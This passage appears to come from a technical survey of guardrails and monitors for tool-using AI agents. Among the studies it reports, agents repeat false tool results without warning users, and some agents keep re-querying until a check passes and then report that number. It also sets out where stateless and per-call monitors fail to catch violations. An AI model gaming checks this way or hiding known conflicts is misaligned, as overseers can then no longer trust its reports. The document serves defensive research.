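Evidence alone barely helped either. The judge that received the extra counts flagged 82.4% of the faulted runs, so the agent usually received a correct warning. It still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the flagged runs.

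An earlier version of the warning had a similar result. Agents still reported the suspect count in 64.4% of warned runs, but their stated confidence fell to 0.43, from 1.00 on tasks without a fault, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found the same pattern with other tools. They tested 14 models with altered results from a web search, a second model that summarises documents, and a program that runs code. When the false content was plausible, agents repeated it in 68.0% of search runs, 40.1% of summary runs and 35.5% of code runs.

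Trusting a search engine over memory is often sensible, especially for facts that change, so a stricter measure includes only the questions that a model had answered correctly without the tool. On those questions, the agents still adopted the false content in 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5% of runs. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they had no search tool, but several answered "Albert II" after reading altered search results.

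Only 4.2% of the search and code answers that repeated false content included a warning to the user about a conflict. But when two Qwen3 models adopted the false result in code runs, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of those runs, and contained the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%.

In a test with six models, agents adopted false code results far more often when they came from a tool (40.2%) than when the user supplied the same output (1.8%). The two conditions also differed in whether the agent had access to the tool, so the source label alone may not explain the whole gap.

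Stronger models and better instructions reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted roughly half of the false search results. Prompting agents to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code. Labelling the false search results as low-reliability lowered search adoption to 70.3%.

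### What withholding costs

SilentGuard mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. On AgentOrchBench, it cut correct answers under faults from 16.4% to 2.4%. Much of this loss comes from one fault, in which the API ignores the word "not". Under this fault, the agent's original count is usually right, but the harness's extra queries return wrong numbers. The identity then fails, so SilentGuard withholds a correct count.

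After finalizing the method, the team also wrote six new fault types and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong counts fell from 61.1% to 24.5% of 216 cases, and correct counts fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. All 53 remaining wrong counts occurred where the identity still held. In most of them, the API also matched words with the same stem as the search term.

Correct answers dropped more when the answer was a list of records instead of a count. On new fault types, wrong lists fell from 37.8% to 11.5%, but correct lists also fell, from 56.7% to 7.1%.

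Automatic repair may avoid some of this loss, but it was less reliable on new types of fault. Dip and colleagues tested a harness that recalculated a failed count in other ways and released the new value if it passed a check. On the faults it was designed for, repair produced 57.3% correct answers and 3.0% wrong ones. On the six new fault types, it released 79 correct counts, compared with SilentGuard's 41, but also 102 wrong ones, almost twice as many as SilentGuard.

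Of those wrong counts, 49 were failed repairs that the harness had marked as verified. In one fault, where part of the database did not respond, 20 of the 36 counts were wrong without a guard and 34 were wrong after repair. The recalculated number can depend on the same broken system as the original, and the user cannot tell a false "verified" value from a true one.

An agent can recover the right answer if the guardrail returns instructions for correcting the request. Dip and colleagues tested this on nine real APIs, using documentation in which they had changed one filter name. The guardrail, SilentGuard, reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. Its pre-call parameter check accounted for almost all of the improvement. With that check alone, 21.0% of answers were wrong and 70.8% were correct.

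That check doesn't help when the parameter name is valid but the value has the wrong format. The team gave agents the wrong date format for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife observations, and the database ignored the dates. Every answer was wrong with the parameter check alone. SilentGuard also changed the filter's value to see whether the count changed, which reduced wrong answers to 20.0% of cases. The agents gave a correct count in only 2.9% of cases and no count in the rest.

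The extra queries also take time. A faulted run on AgentOrchBench took 18.9 seconds with SilentGuard and 9.2 seconds without a guard. The run with SilentGuard also used almost three times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The harness could make fewer queries by stopping at the first failed test, and this detected just as many faults.

### Risk and coverage

A guard that blocked every answer would have no wrong answers, so the error rate alone is a poor basis for choosing a guard. Dip and colleagues also report coverage, the share of runs that end with an answer, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Both depend on how often faults occur, so the team combined the results with and without faults to estimate them for fault rates from 10% to 50%.

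At a fault rate of 25%, agents without a guard answer 90% of tasks, and 24.6% of their answers are wrong. With SilentGuard, they answer 67%, and 3.3% are wrong. Over 1,000 tasks, wrong answers fall from about 221 to about 22, while correct answers fall only from about 680 to about 645, so most of the withheld answers would have been wrong. With automatic repair, agents answer 80% of tasks and 3.9% of their answers are wrong, but this estimate uses only the faults that the team designed the repair to handle.

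Which method is better depends on the harm that a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs λ points. SilentGuard then scores higher than another method when λ exceeds

(correct answers lost) ÷ (wrong answers avoided)

On faulted runs, withholding is better than no guard if a wrong count does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct count does good, since (16.4 − 2.4) ÷ (74.0 − 1.7) is about 0.2. For withholding to be better than automatic repair, that ratio of harm to good must exceed 43.6 on the faults that repair was built for and 0.8 on the new ones. A developer who knows exactly which faults an API has may reasonably prefer repair, but few will know this in advance.

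### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Permission to abstain means telling the agent that it may answer "this cannot be determined". It works well when the tool result itself shows that something is wrong. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash unusable tool results, such as a bank balance of "#Zx!!" or "[REDACTED]". They counted an answer as dishonest if it asserted a value that the result did not support or gave a false reason for withholding one. None of the answers were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but the rate reached 45.3% for redacted values when the tool reported success.

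Adding an instruction to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before the answer reduced dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87% across all types of failure. A prompt that asked the model to verify the result but did not mention an alternative to answering reduced them only to 6.54%. Evidence of the failure was already in the tool's response, and the model mainly needed an accepted way to report it. The benchmark contained only unusable results, so it does not show how often the new instruction would make a model reject good ones.

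Allowing the agent to abstain has little effect when a false count looks normal. On AgentOrchBench, a prompt that warned of silent errors and allowed the agent to abstain left 73.3% of answers wrong. Adding a warning from the count check to this prompt reduced wrong answers to 18.2% on average, but the rate ranged from 0% to 59% across the seven models, so a developer would need to test the particular model before relying on this combination.

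Results for three GPT-5.6 models show how much the outcome depends on the choice of model when the model is left to decide. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers under faults, with the percentage of correct answers on fault-free tasks in brackets.

| Model | No guard | Warning | Warning and permission | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4 (98.6) | 11.3 (77.8) | 2.3 (86.1) | 0.0 (100.0) |
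| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3 (93.1) | 53.9 (68.1) | 35.9 (76.4) | 0.2 (98.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0 (84.7) | 63.2 (69.4) | 45.1 (73.6) | 1.4 (95.8) |

Sol reported the most false counts without a guard but responded well to a warning. Terra and Luna often answered despite the warning. The warnings also lowered accuracy for all three on tasks without a fault, but SilentGuard did not.

Asking the models to run the count check themselves made them too cautious. Wrong answers fell to 4.5% on average, but correct answers on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%. The harness can run the same queries without this effect, because the model sees nothing unusual when a count passes.

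When the harness enforced the check and also removed the false count, the outcome depended far less on the model. In one variant, the harness accepted only verified counts in the final answer but left the false count visible. The open models still got 8.8% of answers wrong, and the GPT-5.6 models got 33.9% wrong. In about half of the open models' errors, the agent kept sending new queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's count.

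## Checking whether a result answers the question

A tool result can be true and still be about the wrong thing. Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent, "Has order 4471 been delivered?" The agent swaps two digits, calls get_order for 4417, and replies, "Yes, order 4417 has been delivered." The reply is correct, but the customer's parcel is still on its way. A schema check would accept both the call and the response. To catch this error, a guardrail has to compare the result with the request. This comparison is usually called a relevance check.

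### Three meanings of relevance

"Relevance" can refer to three different comparisons, and each one needs different information.

| Comparison | What the checker needs | A failure at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Does the call suit the request? | The conversation, the list of tools, the proposed call | A customer asks where a parcel is, and the agent proposes a refund |
| Is the response about what the agent requested? | The call, the response, the agent's plan | get_order returns a page about delivery times |
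| Does the final answer address the user? | The conversation, the tool responses, the answer | A customer asks about delivery, and the agent describes the lamp |

Sometimes an agent should not call any tool. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests this by giving an agent a weather question and only an unsuitable tool, such as a calculator. To judge such cases, a checker needs the full list of tools. The prompt in *From Text to Voice* (2026) gives the judge the conversation, the tools and the agent's response, and counts the agent as correct if it makes no call when no tool fits. GuardianAgentBench's guardrail against irrelevant calls makes the same kind of check.

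A checker may need more than the user's question to judge a tool response. When the first customer asked for a new lamp, get_order returned a price and a delivery date, which looks off topic unless the checker knows that the agent needed the product number for its next call. ALTK's response reviewer, which reads the response with the user's query, could misjudge such intermediate steps.

A check on the final answer often tests whether the answer is grounded, meaning that the tool responses support what it states. A grounded answer can still be irrelevant to the question, as with the reply about order 4417, which is fully supported by that order's record.

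A checker can make these comparisons in several ways. Word overlap is the share of words that two texts have in common. Embedding similarity uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. A score near 1 means the texts are very similar. A model judge, such as ALTK's response reviewer, is the slowest option.

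### A correct answer about the wrong order

Word overlap gives the wrong-order reply a high score because the reply contains four of the five words in the customer's question, "Has order 4471 been delivered?" An honest reply, "I cannot find that order", contains only one.

Embeddings have a similar weakness. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, generated 1,000 sentences about a shareholding that differed only in a number from 1 to 1,000. Sentences with neighbouring numbers had similarity scores close to 1. They also gave 13 embedding models a question such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in the figure. The models ranked the right answer higher 54% of the time on average, and 50% of the time for four-digit whole numbers, which is no better than guessing. In 19 of the 24 models in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar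 Ways* (2026), similarity followed the written form of numbers more closely than their value, so order numbers that look alike may be especially hard to separate.

Ordinary code can catch the error by comparing identifiers. It extracts 4471 from the customer's message, finds 4417 in the proposed call, and rejects the call before it runs. Running the same comparison on the response would catch a get_order tool that returns another customer's order. But the developer has to specify where each identifier should come from. A rule that every identifier must appear in the customer's message would block the stock lookup for L-20, because that product number came from an earlier tool result.

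A detector that looks for invented names and numbers would miss the mistake because order 4417 exists. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes this limit in its own detector, which has no single false item to find when a text links real things wrongly.

Similarity checks are also unreliable for errors that don't involve numbers. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) set a similarity-based detector to catch about 95% of wrong answers and counted how many correct answers it also flagged. It flagged none when the wrong answers came from other questions, but all of them when ChatGPT had written the wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, flagged only 7% of the correct answers, although it caught just 67% of the wrong ones. When the detector was adjusted to catch 67% as well, it still flagged about 78% of correct answers. Similarity can therefore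 help spot a response on a different subject, but it is a poor test of whether a response on the right subject is correct.

### When the request depends on an earlier message

Suppose the customer begins with "I'm waiting for orders 4417 and 4471" and asks a few messages later, "Has the second one been delivered?" The latest message contains no order number to match. If the code searches the whole conversation, it finds both numbers and accepts either order. Comparing word overlap doesn't identify the right order either, because replies about 4417 and 4471 share the same words with the question.

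The checker first has to work out what "the second one" means. If the agent has since shown the orders with the newest first, the phrase may now refer to a different order. A system can store a link between each expression and the thing it refers to. *Semantic Anchoring in Agentic Memory* (2025) gives the example "Did he confirm the taxi time?" A search by embedding similarity found a message about taxi options at 8:30 and 10:00, while a system that had linked "he" to John Smith found his confirmation for 9:00. But it also made mistakes when people shared a name or a conversation had a long chain of pronouns.

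A model judge with the full conversation can attempt the same task, though it may misread the reference just as the agent did. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 model configurations on long Chinese conversations. In one customer-service task, "it" refers to a much earlier rule about refund evidence, and the typical error is to connect it to a more recent ticket about resubmitting documents. GPT-5.5 did best overall but met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. That figure covers six skills, including resolving references, and the team selected tasks partly for their difficulty. Everyday references should be easier, and newer models may do better. When a mistake would have serious consequences, the agent can ask the customer to confirm the order number.

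### How accurate model judges are

A model judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it has to decide. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges can tell if a set of tool calls suits a request. Six models read the request, the tool descriptions and the proposed calls, then scored the calls on tool choice, arguments, order and how much of the request they covered. A program with access to the correct calls scored them on the same criteria.

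On easy requests, the judges' scores matched the program's by about 85% to 96%. On vaguely worded ones, the match was mostly 77% to 82%, and large judges did little better than small ones. Combining all six judges did not help, which suggests they make many of the same mistakes. Giving the judge a reference solution, which a developer could do for common requests, lowered the match by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 points for GPT-5.4. Both penalised workable sequences of calls that differed from the solution.

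*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) measured how well detectors find errors in final answers when the tool's response is available. The table gives F1 scores (out of 100), which combine the share of errors a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right.

| Detector | Answer contradicts the tool | Answer adds unsupported content | Answer omits something needed |
|---|---|---|---|
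| GPT-4o | 55.2 | 68.9 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54.7 | 67.9 | 37.8 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 55.8 | 70.8 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on errors about documents | 70.5 | 78.0 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on ToolHACE | 92.8 | 96.4 | 93.3 |

A small model trained to detect errors did far better than larger models that were only prompted. But many of the errors were planted, and the same methods were used to plant them in the training and test sets, so the trained detector may do worse on an agent's natural mistakes. Omissions deserve particular attention because they were the most common error (32.7%) when four small open models wrote their own answers.

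LLM judges agree with people to varying degrees. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 checked agents' work against explicit written criteria and agreed with a human on 96% of 941 decisions. In *ParaAgent* (2026), a Qwen3 judge agreed with human labels on whether the answer was faithful in 83% of 100 runs, and on whether it was useful in 81%. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that its judge matched the researchers' own judgments on 41 of 50 checks of whether a step had achieved its intended result.

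Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares a fixed rule for groundedness with a judge that read every tool result, and the two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs. But the rule called 20.9% of the answers grounded and the judge only 6.4%. Two checkers that gave verdicts at random in those proportions would agree on

0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 ≈ 75.4%

of the runs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it was 0.09. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which evaluates an assistant for questions about university policy, GPT-5.4 and human raters had a kappa of 0.40 for groundedness but only 0.14 for correctness, where the judge was more generous than the people.

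The SkillForgeBench result suggests asking a judge specific questions. At the shop, "Is this the order the customer means?" is a better question than "Is this response relevant?"

### Short answers that skip the check

A groundedness check cannot catch errors in answers that bypass it. *MemFlow* (Chen, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a system that helps small models answer questions about long conversations and documents. Its validator first rejects empty answers and statements that the information is missing. It then accepts any answer of six words or fewer, any purely numeric answer and any plain yes or no, without checking them against the source. A small model judges whether the retrieved text supports the remaining answers.

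This shortcut skips short factual answers to save model calls, on the assumption that they are almost always correct. But "Yes, order 4417 has been delivered" has exactly six words and would pass unchecked, as would "0 units" and "€40", the two values that matter most in the lamp case.

The validator is still useful, since removing it and its retry lowered accuracy across 4,236 questions from 52.4% to 44.7%. The retries explain little of this difference, because the system adopted a new answer for only 3.4% of questions, and only 10.3% of those answers were correct. Much of the benefit probably comes from withholding unsupported answers, particularly when the conversation never contained the requested information.

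Short answers are often the easiest for ordinary code to check. If the answer is "€40", code can look for that value in the price field of the order record and confirm that the record belongs to the right order. A developer could use this kind of check for short answers and use the model judge only for longer ones.

### When irrelevant evidence is worse than none

An irrelevant result can do an agent more harm than an empty one. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this by changing only what the agent's tool returned, while keeping its prompt, available actions and settings the same. The agent searched Wikipedia-style pages to answer questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from more than one page. It received the correct search results, no evidence, or "shuffled" paragraphs from pages other than the one it had requested.

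The table gives F1 scores for the answers, which here measure how far the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

| Model | Shuffled results | No evidence | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.8 | 52.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.7 | 22.3 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1 | 2.9 | 39.1 |

All three models did worse with shuffled results than with no evidence. GPT-4o could answer many of the questions from memory, but answered almost none of them correctly when the search kept returning irrelevant text. Part of the drop may come from unfinished searches, because GPT-4o used 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps on average. The pattern also appeared with a calculator. Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of arithmetic word problems with a working calculator, 52% without its help, and 14% when it gave wrong results.

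Shuffled text is an extreme case, so the team also gave Qwen2.5-7B pages that were on a related topic but did not contain the answer. It scored 9.5 with these pages, still well below the 22.3 it scored with no evidence. The lasting damage came from repeated bad results, since the score recovered to 39.1 when only the first search was misleading and later ones worked.

These models date from 2024. Newer ones may stop a bad search sooner, but the tests by Yang and colleagues show that they still often accept false results.

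### What a relevance filter gains and loses

One remedy is a filter that removes irrelevant results before the agent reads them. Its value depends on how well the agent can answer without tool results. For Qwen2.5-7B, replacing shuffled results with nothing would gain 17.6 points (22.3 − 4.7), while replacing correct results with nothing would lose 22.5 (44.8 − 22.3), so the filter would need to remove about 1.3 bad results for every good one it removes to break even. That ratio is about 0.3 for GPT-4o and 13 for Llama-3.1-8B, which could answer almost nothing from memory. These estimates are rough because they come from runs in which every result was good or every result was bad.

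Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that drew two results for each query and accepted one only if their words overlapped by at least half. Otherwise, it returned a message that there were no results. The filter checks consistency rather than relevance, so it would accept the wrong order if get_order returned it twice. But in this simulation it let no bad results reach Qwen2.5-7B, so the experiment shows what even a very strict filter can achieve.

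| Share of results corrupted | Results accepted (Qwen2.5-7B) | Change in F1, Qwen2.5-7B | Change in F1, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 527 of 1,043 (51%) | +0.5 | −1.7 |
| 50% | 257 of 1,106 (23%) | +3.6 | −3.3 |
| 70% | 106 of 1,279 (8%) | +5.9 | −4.8 |

When 30% of results were corrupted, a perfect filter would have accepted about 70%. This filter accepted 51%, close to the 49% chance that two independent draws are both good. By this estimate, it discarded more than a quarter of the good results at the lowest corruption rate and over 70% at the highest.

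The filter's effect also depended on what the model already knew. At 70% corruption, the filter raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate by 27.4 points on the 73 questions that the model could answer without tools. On the other 227, the rate fell by 1.3 points, which is small enough to be chance.

The shop's agent faces the same problem as the model did on those 227 questions, because no model can answer from memory whether a parcel has arrived. If a filter removes the record, the agent has to search again or say that it doesn't know. F1 scores "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so the experiment understates the value of a filter where wrong answers do more harm than no answer. After an identifier mismatch, the harness can also tell the agent to call get_order with 4471.

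## Why a check on one call cannot enforce a rule about several

Suppose the shop also sells in the United States, where it limits refunds to $500 per customer per day. A developer adds a pre-call check that blocks any issue_refund call above $500. A customer then reports that three chairs from three orders arrived broken, and the agent proposes a $200 refund for each. The check passes all three calls because each is below $500, and the customer receives $600.

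A lower limit per call does not solve the problem. With a limit of $100, the agent could still pay out $600 in six calls, and the check would block a single legitimate refund of $200. To enforce a limit of five refunds a day, a check would have to count that day's earlier refunds.

Such failures can happen without an attacker or a faulty tool. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, an agent that manages a 5G network lowers the priority of emergency services in small steps. Each step passes its own check, but the network then misses a required recovery time. In the second, a hospital agent speeds up several discharges, each for a good reason, but together they break a rule about total observation time.

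### One call, two histories

The rule allows a call that refunds $200 for order 5120 if the customer has had no other refund, but forbids the same call if the customer has already received $400 in refunds. As with the two catalogues of biological samples, a stateless check receives the same input in both cases, so it must either miss the violation or refuse the legitimate refund.

Making the check's decision random doesn't help. If the check blocks this call with probability p, it wrongly blocks the allowed refund with probability p and wrongly passes the forbidden one with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other. Adding more stateless checks doesn't help either, because their combined verdict still depends only on the call.

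In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured this effect at a simulated support desk. A script produced correct six-step runs, and software then made copies with one fault each, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. For four of the six types of fault, the final reply stayed the same. A judge built on Qwen2.5 14B, which read only the customer's request and the reply, flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it had not detected the faults, and its detection rates would have been misleading without that comparison.

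Some published guardrails have the same limit. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites AgentSpec and Progent, two languages for writing guardrail rules. Both work well against the threats they target, but their rules apply only to the current call.

### One stored number is enough

The shop can enforce its limit by storing one number for each customer and day, the total refunded so far. Before each refund, the monitor adds the proposed amount to the total and allows the call only if the result is at most $500.

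| Proposed refund | Total before | Total if paid | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0 | $200 | Pass |
| $200 | $200 | $400 | Pass |
| $200 | $400 | $600 | Block |

A stateful monitor has to keep only the customer's refund total, not the rest of the transcript, because the rule depends on nothing else about the past. A customer who has received one refund of $400 may get the same further refunds as a customer who has received two of $200. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes the same solution for a daily cap on money transfers, using one counter for each recipient and day and taking the date from a trusted clock.

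The harness has to store the refund total outside the conversation. If the customer reports each chair in a new chat and the total restarts at zero each time, all three refunds pass the check. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) uses the term "policy-invisible" for violations like this, where the agent's visible context lacks the facts that decide whether an action is allowed.

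Calls that run at the same time are another risk. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describes a team that has spent 9 credits of a daily limit of 10. Two agents each propose to spend 1 credit. Both checks read a total of 9 and pass, and spending reaches 11. A stateful monitor has to prevent this, for example by locking the total from the check until the payment is complete.

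An experiment in *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows the benefit of tracking a total across calls. A calendar agent built on Qwen3-30B had the user's consent to disclose a limited amount of information, and each disclosure was acceptable by itself. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the agent's stated purpose reduced that to 20, and a guard that added up the disclosures reduced it to zero. The second guard also blocked none of 120 harmless runs. The test covered only one task, and an agent built on Gemma 4 never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

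### What a monitor can enforce by watching one run

A running total works for the refund limit because a run breaks the rule at a definite moment, the third refund, and nothing later can repair it. Computer scientists call this kind of rule a safety property. Every run that breaks a safety property has a finite beginning, or prefix, that no continuation can repair.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that one common kind of monitor can enforce only safety properties. The monitor watches the steps of a running program and stops the program if the next step would break the rule. It has no information about what the program will do later or could have done instead. Any rule that it enforces must therefore meet three conditions:

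1. The rule judges each run separately, without reference to other runs.
2. If a partial run breaks the rule, every continuation of it does too. The program might end at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope of a later repair.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Schneider gives the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. To enforce it, the monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read a file. Other safety properties need more memory. A running total, for example, can grow without limit, but Schneider expected practical security rules to need only modest storage. Several monitors can run side by side and enforce all their rules together, so a developer can write each rule separately.

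Suppose the shop requires an email after every refund. This rule is not a safety property, because an agent that has issued a refund can still send the email later, so no partial run definitely violates the rule. The shop could adopt a stricter rule that forbids any other call between the refund and the email. A monitor can enforce this by blocking every other call, but the agent may then stop without sending the email. Schneider describes the same limit for a seller who has received a payment. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot guarantee the delivery.

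A monitor can enforce more rules if it can delay a call. *Kairos* (2026) describes a system that can hold an outgoing request and send it later, while the agent continues with provisional data that the system may discard. The shop's monitor could hold the refund until the agent proposes the email, then release both. But the agent would have to write the email before it had a confirmation number.

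Ray applies Schneider's result to pre-call checks on agents. Such a check can enforce exactly the safety properties its memory can track, if it evaluates every condition correctly. Code can reliably test whether a total exceeds $500. But a rule against emailing personal data to strangers requires judging what counts as personal data, and a model will sometimes judge wrongly.

A monitor cannot enforce even every safety property. For example, it cannot enforce a maximum waiting time in seconds, because it cannot stop the clock. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, therefore separate the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Suppose the agent has refunded $400 and an employee then refunds $300 by phone. The agent's monitor can add the $300 to its total, but it cannot stop the employee, so it cannot guarantee that the whole shop stays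 within the limit.

### Giving a judge the whole transcript

A developer might give a model judge the whole transcript instead of using the stored number. The argument about two histories then doesn't apply, because the judge receives different text for each history. But the judge still has to detect the difference and infer what follows from it.

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests guardrails on rules of this kind. Its core is 100 pairs of simulated office workflows. Both runs in a pair end with the same call, but earlier steps make that call a violation in one run and acceptable in the other. In one pair, the agent publishes a product promotion that requires approval, and only one of the runs contains the approval. The team calls these violations state-dependent. In another 24 runs, the violation is visible in the final call itself, for example when the agent sends a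 confidential file to an outside address.

The main measure is residual risk, the share of violations that remain after the guardrail has acted. It ranges from 0, when the guardrail stops every violation, to 1, when it stops none. The last column of the table gives the share of harmless workflows that the agent completed with the guardrail in place.

| Guardrail | Residual risk, violation visible in the call | Residual risk, state-dependent violation | Harmless workflows completed |
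|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Keyword filter | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Llama Guard 3, a content moderation model | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Rules for each step | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Rules that also read earlier steps | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| LLM judge | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| GuardAgent, which reasons about the trajectory | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.94 |

Rules that checked each step alone missed every state-dependent violation. Rules that also read the earlier steps stopped only 8% of these violations, so access to the history made little difference. Both sets also missed at least half of the violations visible in the final call, which suggests that the rules themselves were weak. GuardAgent did best but still missed 39% of the state-dependent violations.

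The LLM judge's score of 0.67 is harder to interpret. Cong and colleagues describe the judge as judging the current action. If it had read only that action, it would also have blocked about a third of the harmless runs, because they end with the same calls. But the agent completed 96% of the harmless workflows with this judge in place, so the judge probably received some context too. Either way, the score doesn't clearly measure how well a judge does with a full transcript.

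The team's own auditor, which used GPT-4o-mini, did much better. It read the user's request, the earlier steps, the policies, and records such as approvals and sensitivity labels. The team prompted it to write down the facts relevant to the policies before judging the final call. It found 96 of the 100 state-dependent violations and accepted 94% of the matching harmless runs. With only the final call and the policies, the same model found 9 violations. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the auditor found 97% of the violations but accepted only 82% of the harmless runs. The GPT-4o-mini version added about 0.4 seconds and 0.3 cents per action.

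The rise from 9 to 96 has several possible causes, because the auditor received the history, the extra records and the instruction to write down the state together. Cong and colleagues report, without giving figures, that a reader with the full history but no written state did not close the gap. The auditor also produced the verdicts behind the residual-risk scores, though it mostly agreed with human annotators (a kappa of 0.83 on state-dependent cases).

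The team deliberately built workflows whose final call looks harmless, so the benchmark does not show how common such violations are in practice. Other benchmarks rarely test for them. Of seven that the team classified, four contained no state-dependent violations, and the highest share in any of them was 14%. A guardrail can therefore score well on most of these benchmarks even if it cannot enforce a rule about several calls.

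### Having the history and working out the state

A transcript can leave out the fact an agent needs while containing enough information to work it out. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tests this with agents that move files, some of which are locked. The first message lists the locked files. Later messages say that a background job has switched a file's lock, but not whether the file is now locked. If a file starts locked and the job switches its lock twice, the agent has to work out from the three messages that the file is locked again.

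The prompt always included the full history of messages and commands. Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete a locked file in 22.8% of its attempts when it wrote no reasoning before each command, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% when it reasoned first. Reasoning first lowered Qwen3.5-9B's rate from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. When tasks had twice as many turns, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 4.6% of attempts even when it reasoned before each command, unless its earlier reasoning also stayed in the prompt.

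Ordinary code can replay the same messages and recover the state of every lock exactly. Giving a model the correct state may not be enough, however, because an accurate table of the locks helped these models less than their own reasoning did. They were small models choosing their own actions, so a larger model acting as a judge may do better. But there is no reason to risk relying on a model for the refund limit, because the code that stores the total can also compare it with $500.

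In *Claw-Eval* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash judged each run using the full transcript, including every tool call, and the source code of the program that graded the runs. It still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the program found by checking the calls against fixed rules. When the judge also received the server's logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. Even with the rules and the evidence, the judge applied the rules less reliably than code did.

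A judge can do well when the run is short and the required steps are explicit. Qwen2.5 14B had failed when it saw only the reply, so Mohammadi gave it every step of the support-desk runs and told it to check each one against a written procedure. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, including every refund without an eligibility check, and none of the 100 correct runs. It did worse when it read every step but was told to judge only the reply.

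This result comes from only 100 correct runs, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs in everyday use contained a fault, nearly half of the judge's alarms would be false. The choice of model also matters, since Llama 3.1 8B flagged every correct run under the same instructions.

Agents also overlook evidence in their own trajectories. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs by groups of agents, labeled with an AI system's help. In most of these runs, the trajectory already contained evidence that would have stopped the run if any agent had acted on it.

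### Rules that compare two runs

Some rules are impossible to enforce from a single run, even with a complete transcript and a perfect judge. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant. The user asks it to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share when the user is free or busy, but not why.

In one run, a busy slot contains an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another run, the same busy slot contains a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. The request and the free times are the same in both runs. Both offered slots are free, so each offer is acceptable by itself. But the offer changes with the reason the slot is busy, so a colleague who knows this pattern could infer from the offer that the user has an interview.

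The rule that the assistant breaks is about pairs of runs. For any runs a and b:

If request(a) = request(b) and free times(a) = free times(b), then disclosure(a) = disclosure(b).

Computer scientists call a rule about sets of runs a hyperproperty. This rule is a 2-safety property because two finite runs are enough to prove a violation. It fails Schneider's first condition. He used rules against information leaks as an example of rules that no one can check by looking at each run separately.

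Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this rule. A single run cannot break the rule, because its disclosure always matches itself. Any alarm about a single run is therefore false, so a monitor that never raises false alarms must accept every run.

More information about the current run solved the refund problem, but it cannot help here because the monitor already has the whole run. The missing information is the offer the assistant would have made if the calendar had contained a different reason.

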